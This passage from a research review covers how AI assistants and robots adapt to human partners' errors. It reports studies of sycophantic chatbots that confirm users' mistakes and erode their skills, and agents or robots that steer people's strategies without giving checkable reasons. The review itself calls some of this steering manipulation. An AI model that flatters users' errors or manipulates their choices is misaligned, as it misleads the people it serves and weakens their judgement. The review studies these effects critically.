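The agent can avoid this trap by occasionally trying the ambitious action even when its estimate of the partner favors playing safe. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the partner is reliable and succeeds 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that the partner succeeds only 10% of the time. The overall chance of success is 26%, so one attempt loses an average of 1.18 points compared with playing safe. But if the attempt succeeds, the chance that the partner is reliable rises to 69%, and the ambitious action then earns an average of 5.58 points a round. Since the attempt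 will probably fail, its average benefit is 0.41 points for each later round, so at least three more rounds must remain to make up the loss. The agent should still choose a moment when a failure would do little damage.

In tasks that call for matching, an underestimate of the partner can survive even when the partner acts. Fehr and Tyran (1999), in *Strategic Complementarity, Nominal Rigidity and the Non-Neutrality of Money*, point out that two rational players can produce an error that neither would make alone if each believes the other is irrational. In the table-carrying example, suppose both people know the right height but each expects the other to hold the table $e$ too low. Both lower their ends by $0.67e$. Each then sees the other holding the table too low, roughly as expected, and has little reason to doubt the belief. If the task called for offsetting, each would move in the opposite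 direction from what the other expected, and the mistaken belief would be obvious.

There is good evidence that people do this. In an earlier pricing experiment that Fehr and Tyran describe, players had to match each other, and the tables stated earnings in the misleading currency. After a cut in the money supply, prices in all-human groups took a long time to settle near the new equilibrium. When one person played with three computers and knew that they would respond rationally, prices adjusted very quickly. This suggests that the currency didn't badly confuse most players, but they expected it to confuse other people. The all-human groups lost roughly half of their income while prices were out of equilibrium.

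## What happens to people whose errors are accommodated?

In theory, an agent that adapts to a partner's mistake can leave the partner with less reason to correct it. Experiments with people have looked for three effects. The error may persist, meaning that the person keeps making it. It may spread to other people's judgement or work. The person may also lose skill and do worse alone after a period of help, even if the help was always right. Most studies test for only one of these effects, so a finding that an error persisted doesn't show that anyone lost a skill.

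### Errors that return through the assistant

Chatbots tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. This is a form of accommodation, because the chatbot builds its advice around the user's mistake.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) traced errors through this loop. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots each did four survival exercises. In each, they ranked items for an imagined emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. The researchers scored the top six items against an expert ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, with the most weight on the highest places.

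People's first rankings contained 2.21 wrong items on average. The more wrong items a person listed, the more wrong items GPT-4o recommended (p = .015). The coefficient was 0.264, so if the relationship is linear, four extra mistakes by the person went with about one extra mistake in the advice. Final scores were also lower when GPT-4o repeated more of a person's wrong items. For the same overall overlap between ranking and advice, the score was about 0.09 lower when it repeated all of them than when it repeated none.

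Both links are only correlations, because nobody assigned people good or bad first rankings. An item that looks useful but isn't could mislead a person and GPT-4o independently, and people who knew less might have finished lower whatever advice they got. Everyone used the chatbot, so the study can't show whether they would have done better alone.

The researchers did randomise the training that people received halfway through. One group learned to leave their own assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence, while the other learned general prompting. The first group's training had no detectable effect on how many wrong items GPT-4o repeated or on final scores. But it cut by about three-quarters the odds that GPT-4o would put a wrong item in the same position as the user had. Both groups had also watched a video that mentioned sycophancy, so the comparison doesn't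 show what a simple warning achieves.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) controlled how a chatbot responded to a person's error. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. A typical wrong guess is that the numbers go up by two. Participants stated a guess and their confidence in it three times, and between guesses the chatbot, running GPT-5.1, gave them another example.

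| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one with orders to confirm every guess, though all the examples in the confirming version fitted the true rule. The trouble is that 8-10-12 fits both "up by two" and "all even". Someone who thinks the chatbot picks examples independently should become more confident in "up by two", because random even numbers would rarely happen to rise that way. Batista and Griffiths show that this misleads even a perfectly logical person. Suppose the person has seen evidence $d_0$ and picks a guess in proportion to how likely they think it is, and the chatbot then draws an example $d_1$ to suit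 that guess. For any possible rule $h$, the average belief afterwards is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0).$$

Across many people, belief in the true rule doesn't rise, while each person tends to grow surer of their own guess. With random examples, seven people in ten still missed the rule, but they knew they hadn't found it. The task was abstract and took about five minutes, so it is weak evidence about beliefs that people hold strongly.

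In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot designed to confirm their misconceptions and one with a chatbot designed to correct them. They achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one (p = .003). Their beliefs became significantly more accurate only with the correcting chatbot, yet 17 of the 24 didn't notice that the other was more agreeable. Correction sometimes failed, as when one student rejected accurate advice about a fault and then rated the chatbot unreliable for giving it. A hidden model with the solutions also helped both chatbots, whereas an ordinary assistant would have to spot misconceptions unaided.

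The same thing can happen in personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong. Those who read a supportive reply felt 62% and 43% more "in the right" than those who read a critical one, and were 28% and 21% less willing to make amends. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own, and the differences were smaller, at 25% for feeling in the right and 10% for willingness to make amends. Nobody established who was at fault in those conflicts, so some of the extra confidence may have been justified. The experiments also measured people's intentions rather than what they went on to do, so some may have apologised later.

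### Is an agreeable assistant worse than none?

These experiments compare one kind of assistance with another. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) also includes people who had no chatbot. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how far to revise a belief. They first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

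The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot, and accuracy on questions with a right answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't drive them apart compared with having no chatbot (p = .34). Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

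Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the chatbot's facts and arguments. This would explain why the number task went so badly, where the examples were the only information participants received and nothing made up for the way the chatbot chose them. On this evidence, an agreeable assistant is often better than none for a single decision, and a franker one would be better still. The participants didn't repeat the decisions later without help, so the experiment can't show whether they had learned anything.

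### Errors that spread to other people

An assistant that learns from many people can pass a mistake from one group to another. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 people. In the main one, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The researchers trained a neural network on 50 people's answers and then had 50 new people work with it.

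| Who judged the faces | Sets called "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Network trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New people, before working with the network | 49.9% |
| New people, in the last block with the network | 61.4% |

The new participants answered each set before seeing the network's answer to it, so they had taken on its bias and weren't just copying it. In a parallel chain in which people learned from other people, the bias didn't grow. The network's answers were more biased than a person's, and people also trusted them more, changing their minds in 33% of disagreements with the network but only 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers described the network as a human, the last block reached only 55.3%.

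The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. Suppose 53% of the answers are "sad" and the faces give no clue which ones. A program that answers "sad" 53% of the time will match $0.53^2 + 0.47^2 = 50.2\%$ of the answers, but one that always answers "sad" will match 53%. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random answers with a three-point lean towards "sad", after which it classified every set as sad. When they trained it on correct answers with the same lean, the bias stayed at three points. By the same logic, a model cloned from human play would exaggerate a common mistake if it always took the most likely action, but not if it chose each action as often as people do.

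In another task, accurate assistance also improved people's own judgements. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, and their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 while they worked with an accurate algorithm. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points shifted their estimates by about 2. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally strong by the researchers' measures. People made all these estimates while still working with the algorithms, so the results don't show how long either effect lasts.

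Work done with AI help doesn't always cause problems for the next person who uses it. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment with 151 professional developers in which AI assistance cut the median task time by 31%. Other developers then extended the code without AI, and their speed and the quality of their work didn't differ significantly depending on whether the original developer had used AI. The experiment didn't test what the original developers had learned.

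### Skills that fade or never form

Researchers have to take help away to find out whether it weakens people's skills. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly 1,000 students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial covered about fifty classrooms at a high school in Turkey over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version designed as a tutor, and some without AI. Compared with practice without AI, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor. On a later test without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who had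 used the tutor, which gave hints without giving away answers, did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI, despite their much higher practice grades.

Much shorter exposure can also affect later work. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three randomised trials lasting about 15 minutes each. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions with or without GPT-5, then answered three more questions alone.

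| Final questions, without AI | Solved after AI help | Solved by people who had no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% |

The gap in the first trial is probably larger than the real effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, and people with the chatbot could easily solve that many. This rule and an attention check removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it. The second trial used a pretest instead, and the gap shrank to six points. People who had used AI also skipped more of the final questions, although the difference wasn't significant in the second trial. Fifteen minutes is too short for anyone to forget how to add fractions, so part of the effect is probably that people tried less hard. Nobody tested whether the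 effect lasted until the next day.

For programmers, the problem was failing to learn a new skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks using a programming library that was new to them. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. On a quiz afterwards, the developers with AI averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding faults in code. The developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. This probably taught them how to find faults, and they would have missed that practice if an assistant had prevented every error.

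All three studies suggest that the kind of help matters. The table shows scores on the later test, which people took without AI. Scores for the school trial are scaled so that the students who never had AI score 100.

| Test | After getting answers from AI | After getting hints or explanations | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 83 | About 100 | 100 |
| Fractions, second trial | 65% | 76% | 77% |
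| Programming library | 39% | 65% | 67% |

Researchers assigned the type of help only in the school trial. In the other two, people chose how to use the assistant, and the programming figures come from just four people who had it write everything and seven who asked only about concepts. Comparing people who chose differently can be badly misleading. In the fractions trial, people who had the chatbot but said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Having an unused chatbot is unlikely to have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), where people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone and those who hadn't solved 3.86.

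In most of these studies, people were learning something new or practising briefly. Evidence that experts lose a skill they already have is weaker. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors' detection in colonoscopies done without AI declined after they began working with it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, patient mix or wider trends. It proposes introducing the AI at randomly chosen times and testing people without it.

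Some studies found no loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites work by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people at the time but didn't change how well they later performed without it. The review concludes that trials so far haven't established lasting skill loss. Studies of larger datasets can follow people for longer, but they don't assign help at random. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of records from a mathematics platform, covering eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems by how easily students could hand them to a chatbot, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent studying and how much they learned from studying.

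### When the body relies on the correction

Researchers studied this problem in movement learning long before chatbots. A robot can guide a learner's hand, or a sound can signal when a movement goes wrong. The guidance hypothesis predicts that too much of this help will improve performance during practice but harm it once the help is removed, because learners attend to the guidance and neglect their own senses. In a study of golf putting, *The Limitations of Being a Copycat*, guidance by sound and vision improved performance immediately, but the benefit didn't last. In a balance task, *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* found that people who got feedback on 67% of attempts improved and kept the improvement, while those who got it on every attempt didn't improve and later got worse.

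The body adapts to the forces around it, including those from a robot's physical guidance, and *Haptic Guidance Needs to Be Intuitive Not Just Informative* notes that this adaptation interferes with movement once the guidance stops. Someone who has learned to steer while a robot pulls gently to the left may veer right when the pull disappears. This differs from the drop in persistence after chatbot use, because the person is still trying but has learned a movement that doesn't work without the robot.

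One remedy is to enlarge people's errors instead of accommodating them. *It Pays to Go Off-Track* compared forces that reduced people's errors in tracing a curve with forces that enlarged them, and found that practising with enlarged errors helped people learn. People who practised with reduced errors hardly became more independent, needing correction for about 45% of each attempt early in practice and 43% at the end.

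The hypothesis doesn't hold for every task. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learning to coordinate their arm joints remembered the movement better after constant sound feedback than after feedback half the time. In the balance study, feedback on only 33% of attempts brought no significant improvement. *A robotic wheelchair trainer* found that physical guidance can also help, as children learned to steer a real wheelchair with the help of a joystick that guided their hands. The same researchers had earlier seen robot guidance help less skilled players learn pinball. They suggest that guidance is especially good for teaching when to move, which is hard to discover by trial and error in a fast task.

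### When there is no skill to protect

For some people and tasks, a fading skill isn't a concern. Someone who can't raise an arm wouldn't learn anything from trying to reach the top shelf, so a robot can always do it for them without eroding a skill. The same applies when practice can't shorten a person's reaction time any further. If every spacecraft carried the landing software described earlier, it wouldn't matter much whether people could land without it. However, there is little direct evidence on permanent help of this kind, because the wheelchair study tested guidance as training.

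One-off tasks are similar. A person who will make a decision only once gains from better advice and has no later attempt at which to miss the practice. More generally, the cost depends on how often the help will be available. Suppose the school trial's percentages applied to some job, with results 48% better with AI and 17% worse without it. If AI is available for a share $q$ of the work, the person does better overall than someone who never had it when

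$$1.48q + 0.83(1-q) > 1,$$

which means when $q$ is more than about 26%. That is no comfort to a school, where working alone is the point. It also counts every task equally, and the few tasks without AI may be the emergencies. And if the person has to catch the assistant's mistakes, they need the skill even while the help is there.

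## Can an agent lead a partner to a better strategy?

An agent can try to lead its partner, by acting in ways that get the partner to adopt a better strategy, instead of working around the partner's error. Leading usually loses points at first, because the agent has to make moves that don't suit the partner's current strategy. It improves the final score only if the partner responds and enough of the task remains to make up the lost points.

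### The cheapest route to the best result

Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, calculated the cost of leading a very simple partner. Two players share a payoff, choose at the same time and can't communicate. The partner looks at the agent's last few actions, assumes the agent will go on choosing each of them equally often, and best responds. The payoffs in their example are:

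| | Partner plays b0 | Partner plays b1 | Partner plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent plays a1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Agent plays a2 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The pair has been earning 25 points a round by playing a0 and b0, and neither player can gain by changing alone. Suppose the partner remembers only the agent's last action. If the agent switches directly to a2, the pair earns nothing in the next round, because the partner is still responding to a0. The partner then switches to b2, and they earn 40 a round from then on. The agent can also play a1 for one round before a2, in which case the pair earns 10, then 33, then 40.

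Stone and colleagues define the cost of a route as the points lost compared with earning 40 every round, including the 15 lost in the starting round. The jump has a cost of $15 + 40 = 55$, and the gradual route has a lower cost of $15 + 30 + 7 = 52$. In the first two rounds after the starting round, the pair earns 43 points on the gradual route, compared with 50 if the agent had stayed with a0. After three rounds, the gradual route is ahead by 83 to 75.

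A longer memory makes the partner slower to respond. If the partner remembers three actions, the agent has to play a2 twice, earning no points, before the partner moves, and the jump loses 95 points in total. The gradual route now takes five rounds and loses 96. (The paper gives 106 because it uses the 25 points earned in the starting round as that round's loss, which should be 15.) The jump is therefore slightly better, but its total payoff overtakes that of staying put only in the sixth round.

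Gradual routes are often worth considering. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten actions per player and a partner who remembered one action. In 928 of them, a gradual route beat an immediate jump from at least one starting point. The best destination can also depend on how often the partner acts at random. In one example, the agent should aim for a result worth 100 if the partner does so 30% of the time, but for one worth 99 at 40%, because the agent's action for that result has a higher average value across all the partner's possible actions.

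Leading a partner is still ad hoc teamwork, because the partner's decision rule never changes in these games. The agent changes only the evidence the partner responds to. But Stone and colleagues assume that the agent knows the partner's rule exactly, and that the game lasts long enough for the gains from leading to outweigh the losses. With several teammates, the agent may be unable to lead the team to the best joint action. Agmon and Stone show in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* that the agent's best option may then be to lead the team into a repeating cycle of good joint actions.

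### When is a demonstration worth a turn?

The partner in that game knows the payoffs well enough to respond correctly, but other partners don't know which option is good. Stone and Kraus (2010), in *To Teach or not to Teach?*, imagine two robots that take turns collecting cans from beaches. Nobody can reprogram the older robot, which goes to whichever of two beaches has yielded more cans on average so far. The newer robot has information about the typical yield of both beaches, and of a third, richer beach that the older robot can't reach. Each robot sees what the other brings back. The newer robot can go to the richest beach, or it can go to the better of the other two to show its partner what that beach yields.

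Suppose the three beaches yield 10, 9 and 5 cans on average. The older robot has data from one trip to each of its two beaches, which happened to yield 6 cans at the better one and 7 at the worse one, so it is about to choose the worse one. Each robot has one trip left. If the newer robot goes to the richest beach, they collect $10 + 5 = 15$ cans on average. If it goes to the 9-can beach and returns with more than 8, the older robot's average for that beach rises above 7, and it goes there too. If that happens more than half the time, the expected total is above 16. In general, with one turn left each, teaching is worthwhile when

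$$\mu_* - \mu_1 < \eta\,(\mu_1 - \mu_2).$$

Here $\mu_*$ is the average yield of the teacher's best option, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are those of the learner's better and worse options, and $\eta$ is the chance that the demonstration changes the learner's choice.

Stone and Kraus prove that the teacher should never demonstrate the learner's worse option, or the one the learner is about to choose anyway. The teacher also shouldn't teach while the learner has untried options, because this learner always tries those first.

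Having more turns left doesn't always make teaching more worthwhile. In one example, the learner has seen an average of 3.4 from an option actually worth 1, and 3 from an option actually worth 2. With one turn left, a demonstration is worth the tiny loss of reward. With two turns left, the learner will try the worse option, see its average fall to about 2.2 and switch without help. When Stone and Kraus computed the best action in 81,600 situations from another example, teaching was best in only 1,300. A demonstration is most useful when the learner is about to make a mistake that its own experience won't correct in time.

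### Breaking even over ten rounds

With a person, the agent can't be sure that leading will work. Suppose accommodation earns 6 points a round. Leading earns 2 points in each of the first two rounds, then 8 a round if it works and 6 if it doesn't. Over ten rounds, accommodation earns 60 points. If leading works with probability $p$, it earns an average of

$$2 \times 2 + 8\,[8p + 6(1-p)] = 52 + 16p,$$

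which is more than 60 only when $p$ is above one half. For a task of $n$ rounds, the threshold is $4/(n-2)$. With 22 rounds, a 20% chance is enough to break even. With six or fewer, leading can't come out ahead even if it is certain to work.

The threshold also depends on what happens when leading fails. If the agent can tell after one round that the partner won't change, and goes back to accommodating, the threshold over ten rounds falls to one third. But if a failed attempt annoys the partner so much that the pair earns only 5 points a round afterwards, the threshold rises to two thirds. To lead well, the agent therefore has to recognise reluctance early and stop before the attempt damages the partnership.

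### Robots that give way to reluctant people

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, designed a robot to lead its partner to a better strategy. A person and the robot have to turn a table before carrying it through a door. The robot should face the door so that its sensor has a view of the exit, but the person may prefer to turn the table the other way. If they push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

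The robot models each person's adaptability, $\alpha$, as the chance that they switch to the robot's strategy after a disagreement. It starts by treating five values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates these probabilities as the person acts. In a simplified version of the model, the estimated chance that the person will switch at the next disagreement starts at 50% and falls to 25% after one refusal and 17% after two. In the full method, the robot weighs the possible benefit of another disagreement, including what it would reveal about the person, against the delay.

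Sixty-nine people tried the task online, choosing moves with buttons and watching videos of the result. The instructions had nudged them towards the worse strategy, and the researchers excluded anyone who preferred the robot's strategy from the start. With the adaptive robot, 57% of people ended up using the better strategy, compared with 26% with a robot that learned the person's preference and followed it (p = .036). A third robot never gave way, so everyone had to adopt its strategy to finish. People rated it as less trustworthy than the adaptive robot (p = .048), though satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two.

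If a robot gives way to a partner, it can be harder to change the partner's strategy later. In a follow-up with 43 people, those who had held out trusted the robot more afterwards and felt more confident in their own ability. Only 13% of them changed strategy when the robot tried again. In another study, 58 people turned the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had held out over the table, 79% also held out in the hallway, and some said they did so because the robot had given in before.

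Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, tested the idea with a real robot arm. Fifty-one people used a joystick to guide the arm towards one of two bottles. Only the arm could move anything, so a robot rewarded only for the result would ignore the joystick. The designers therefore penalised it for disagreeing with the user. The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, while each step of clear disagreement subtracted 0.32, so about three such steps cancelled the better bottle's one-point advantage.

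Nine of the 16 people who worked with the adaptive robot ended the last of three trials at the better bottle. With an obedient robot, which followed people's wishes, 15 of 17 went to their original choice every time. People trusted the adaptive robot more than an inflexible one that always went to the better bottle (p = .010), and trust in the adaptive and obedient robots did not differ significantly. However, the researchers had warned only people with the adaptive or obedient robot that it might not follow their inputs, which may explain part of the inflexible robot's lower rating.

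Neither bottle was really better, because the researchers asked each person which bottle they wanted first and then assigned the higher value to the other one. People changed their minds anyway. The experiment shows that a robot can influence people's choices while keeping their trust, but the robot would presumably have influenced them just as well if it had been wrong.

### Learning to steer from recordings

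The designers of these robots listed the possible strategies in advance. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) instead had agents discover ways to influence people by learning from recordings of human pairs playing Overcooked. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings which actions lead to high scores, without playing further games.

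In one kitchen, a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter beside the person and go off to fetch ingredients. In one game, the person dropped the onion they were carrying and plated the soup. Nobody had passed a plate this way in the recordings, but some players had put plates down and others had picked up plates that were nearby. The agent could combine the two because it estimates the value of an action partly from what tends to happen next:

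$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and the agent's next action, and $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. If a delivery is worth 40 points and half the time people use a nearby plate to make one, leaving a plate beside them is worth about 20 points before discounting. The algorithm also lowers its estimates for actions that the recordings don't support, which makes it less likely to rely on unfounded guesses about how people will react.

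In a second experiment, the agent tried to change the person's strategy for the rest of the game. Soups made only of tomatoes earned double, so the agent needed its partner to stop fetching onions. Hong and colleagues trained a network to summarize recent play as a short list of numbers that helped predict what would happen next. The agent used this summary to track the partner's current strategy. It learned to block the way to the onions until the person headed for the tomatoes, then return to its own work.

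Ten people tested the agents, playing 30 games with each method in each kitchen. The agents trained to influence people scored higher than agents that copied the recordings and, in the first experiment, higher than a fictitious co-play agent. In the second experiment, Hong and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted cook who always fetched onions. With this partner, all the agents scored about the same, which is good evidence that the advantage with people came from changing people's behavior. Scores were also higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence, since the first soup takes time to cook and people improve with practice.

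Some of the agents from 2025 and 2026 described earlier also lead their partners. The *ConventionPlay* agents lead when a partner seems able to follow, NestRL leads by choosing a salad first, and o3 led with its opening message in Davidson and colleagues' maze. Most of these partners could already carry out a good plan and needed help settling on one, which is easier than teaching someone a strategy they don't know. The results also don't show whether the partner would keep the better strategy after the agent left.

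### Is steering people manipulation?

If an agent blocks the way to the onions, a person may switch to tomatoes without learning that tomatoes are worth more. The agent has then changed their behaviour without giving them a reason they could assess, which can fairly be called manipulation even if the score goes up. This is especially hard to defend when telling the person about the tomato bonus in one sentence would have had the same effect.

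The agent may also be wrong about what is better. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that influence can make people do worse if the agent has the wrong goal or misunderstands the situation. They cite recommender systems, which they blame for wasted time on social media and for polarisation. They call for agents that properly account for their own uncertainty.

In the ten-round example, suppose leading always works, but the new strategy might pay 4 points a round instead of 8. If it pays 4 and the pair is then stuck with it, they earn 36 points in total instead of 68. Accommodation earns 60, so leading is better on average only if the chance that the new strategy pays 4 is below 25%.

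**Reversibility** makes mistakes less harmful. If the pair notices after one round that the new strategy is worse and goes back to earning 6, a mistaken attempt still yields 50 points. Leading is then worthwhile as long as the chance of being wrong is below 44%. But the option to go back only helps people who notice that they are worse off. In the repeated table task, everyone who had adopted the robot's strategy kept it in the second part. They may have been content with it, but the table reached its goal either way, so they had little reason to reconsider.

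**Explanation** deals more directly with the charge of manipulation. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, added speech to the table task and tested it online with 151 people:

| What the robot could do | People who adopted its strategy |
|---|---|
| Only push the table | 60% |
| Also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
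| Also say "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The direct request worked significantly better than either alternative, and trust was equivalent to trust in the silent robot. The other two rows did not differ significantly. Several people doubted that the robot knew best, and one said "he thinks that he knows better than me". Removing "I think" raised the rate to 90% in a follow-up, but the change was not significant and people remained sceptical. With the payoffs of the ten-round example, leading would be worth 61.6 points at a 60% success rate and 68 points at 100%.

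Nikolaidis and colleagues treat the robot's claim to know best as an explanation of its actions, but the robot gave no reason that anyone could check. It never mentioned that it needed to face the door to see the exit, so the experiment is better evidence about claims of authority than about explanation. They contrast it with a driving study by Koo and colleagues, in which messages such as "There is an obstacle ahead" improved performance. A driver can check that message by looking at the road. Bo and colleagues' 2025 experiment with a correcting chatbot is more recent evidence that telling people about a mistake can help.

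**Consent** is harder to establish from these experiments. A request gives people a chance to refuse, and the robot was designed to give way if they kept refusing. But when everyone complies with a request that comes without a reason, some of them may just be obeying. The warning in the joystick study was a limited form of disclosure, and the study didn't test its effect by comparing people who did and didn't receive it while using the same robot. Also, someone who accepts that a robot may ignore the joystick hasn't agreed to let it change their mind about which bottle to choose.

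**Showing the better option** lets people judge from what they see. In Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues' *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a person and a robot cleared a table three times. The robot couldn't lift the farther of two bottles unless the person emptied it first, and it might knock over a bin while reaching for the nearer one. If the robot tried to move both bottles, the team would earn nothing until the person learned to empty the far bottle and move the bin, after which it would earn 4 points a round. If the robot did nothing, the team would earn 2 points a round. The researchers assumed a 90% chance that one failure would teach the person the right response. The expected total is then about 7.6 points if the robot tries both bottles and fails in the first round, compared with 6 if it does nothing.

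In an experiment with sixty people, the robot that began with this deliberate failure earned 42% more than one whose model assumed that any failure would teach people about all of its limits. The difference was 52% when the experimenter checked after each round what people had learned. The second robot began by reaching for the nearer bottle, which taught people nothing about the heavy one. In the version without checks, six of ten people then failed to empty the heavy bottle before that robot tried to lift it. With the robot that began with the deliberate failure, 73% of people responded correctly in the second round and everyone did in the third.

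The experimenter also told people that the robot had exceeded its motor limits and briefly explained what that meant, so the result supports combining demonstration with explanation. The robot was still not fully open with people, because it failed on purpose to teach them something its designers already knew. It could have asked the person to empty the bottle before the first round. That would have avoided the failure and given the person a reason they could check by lifting the bottle.
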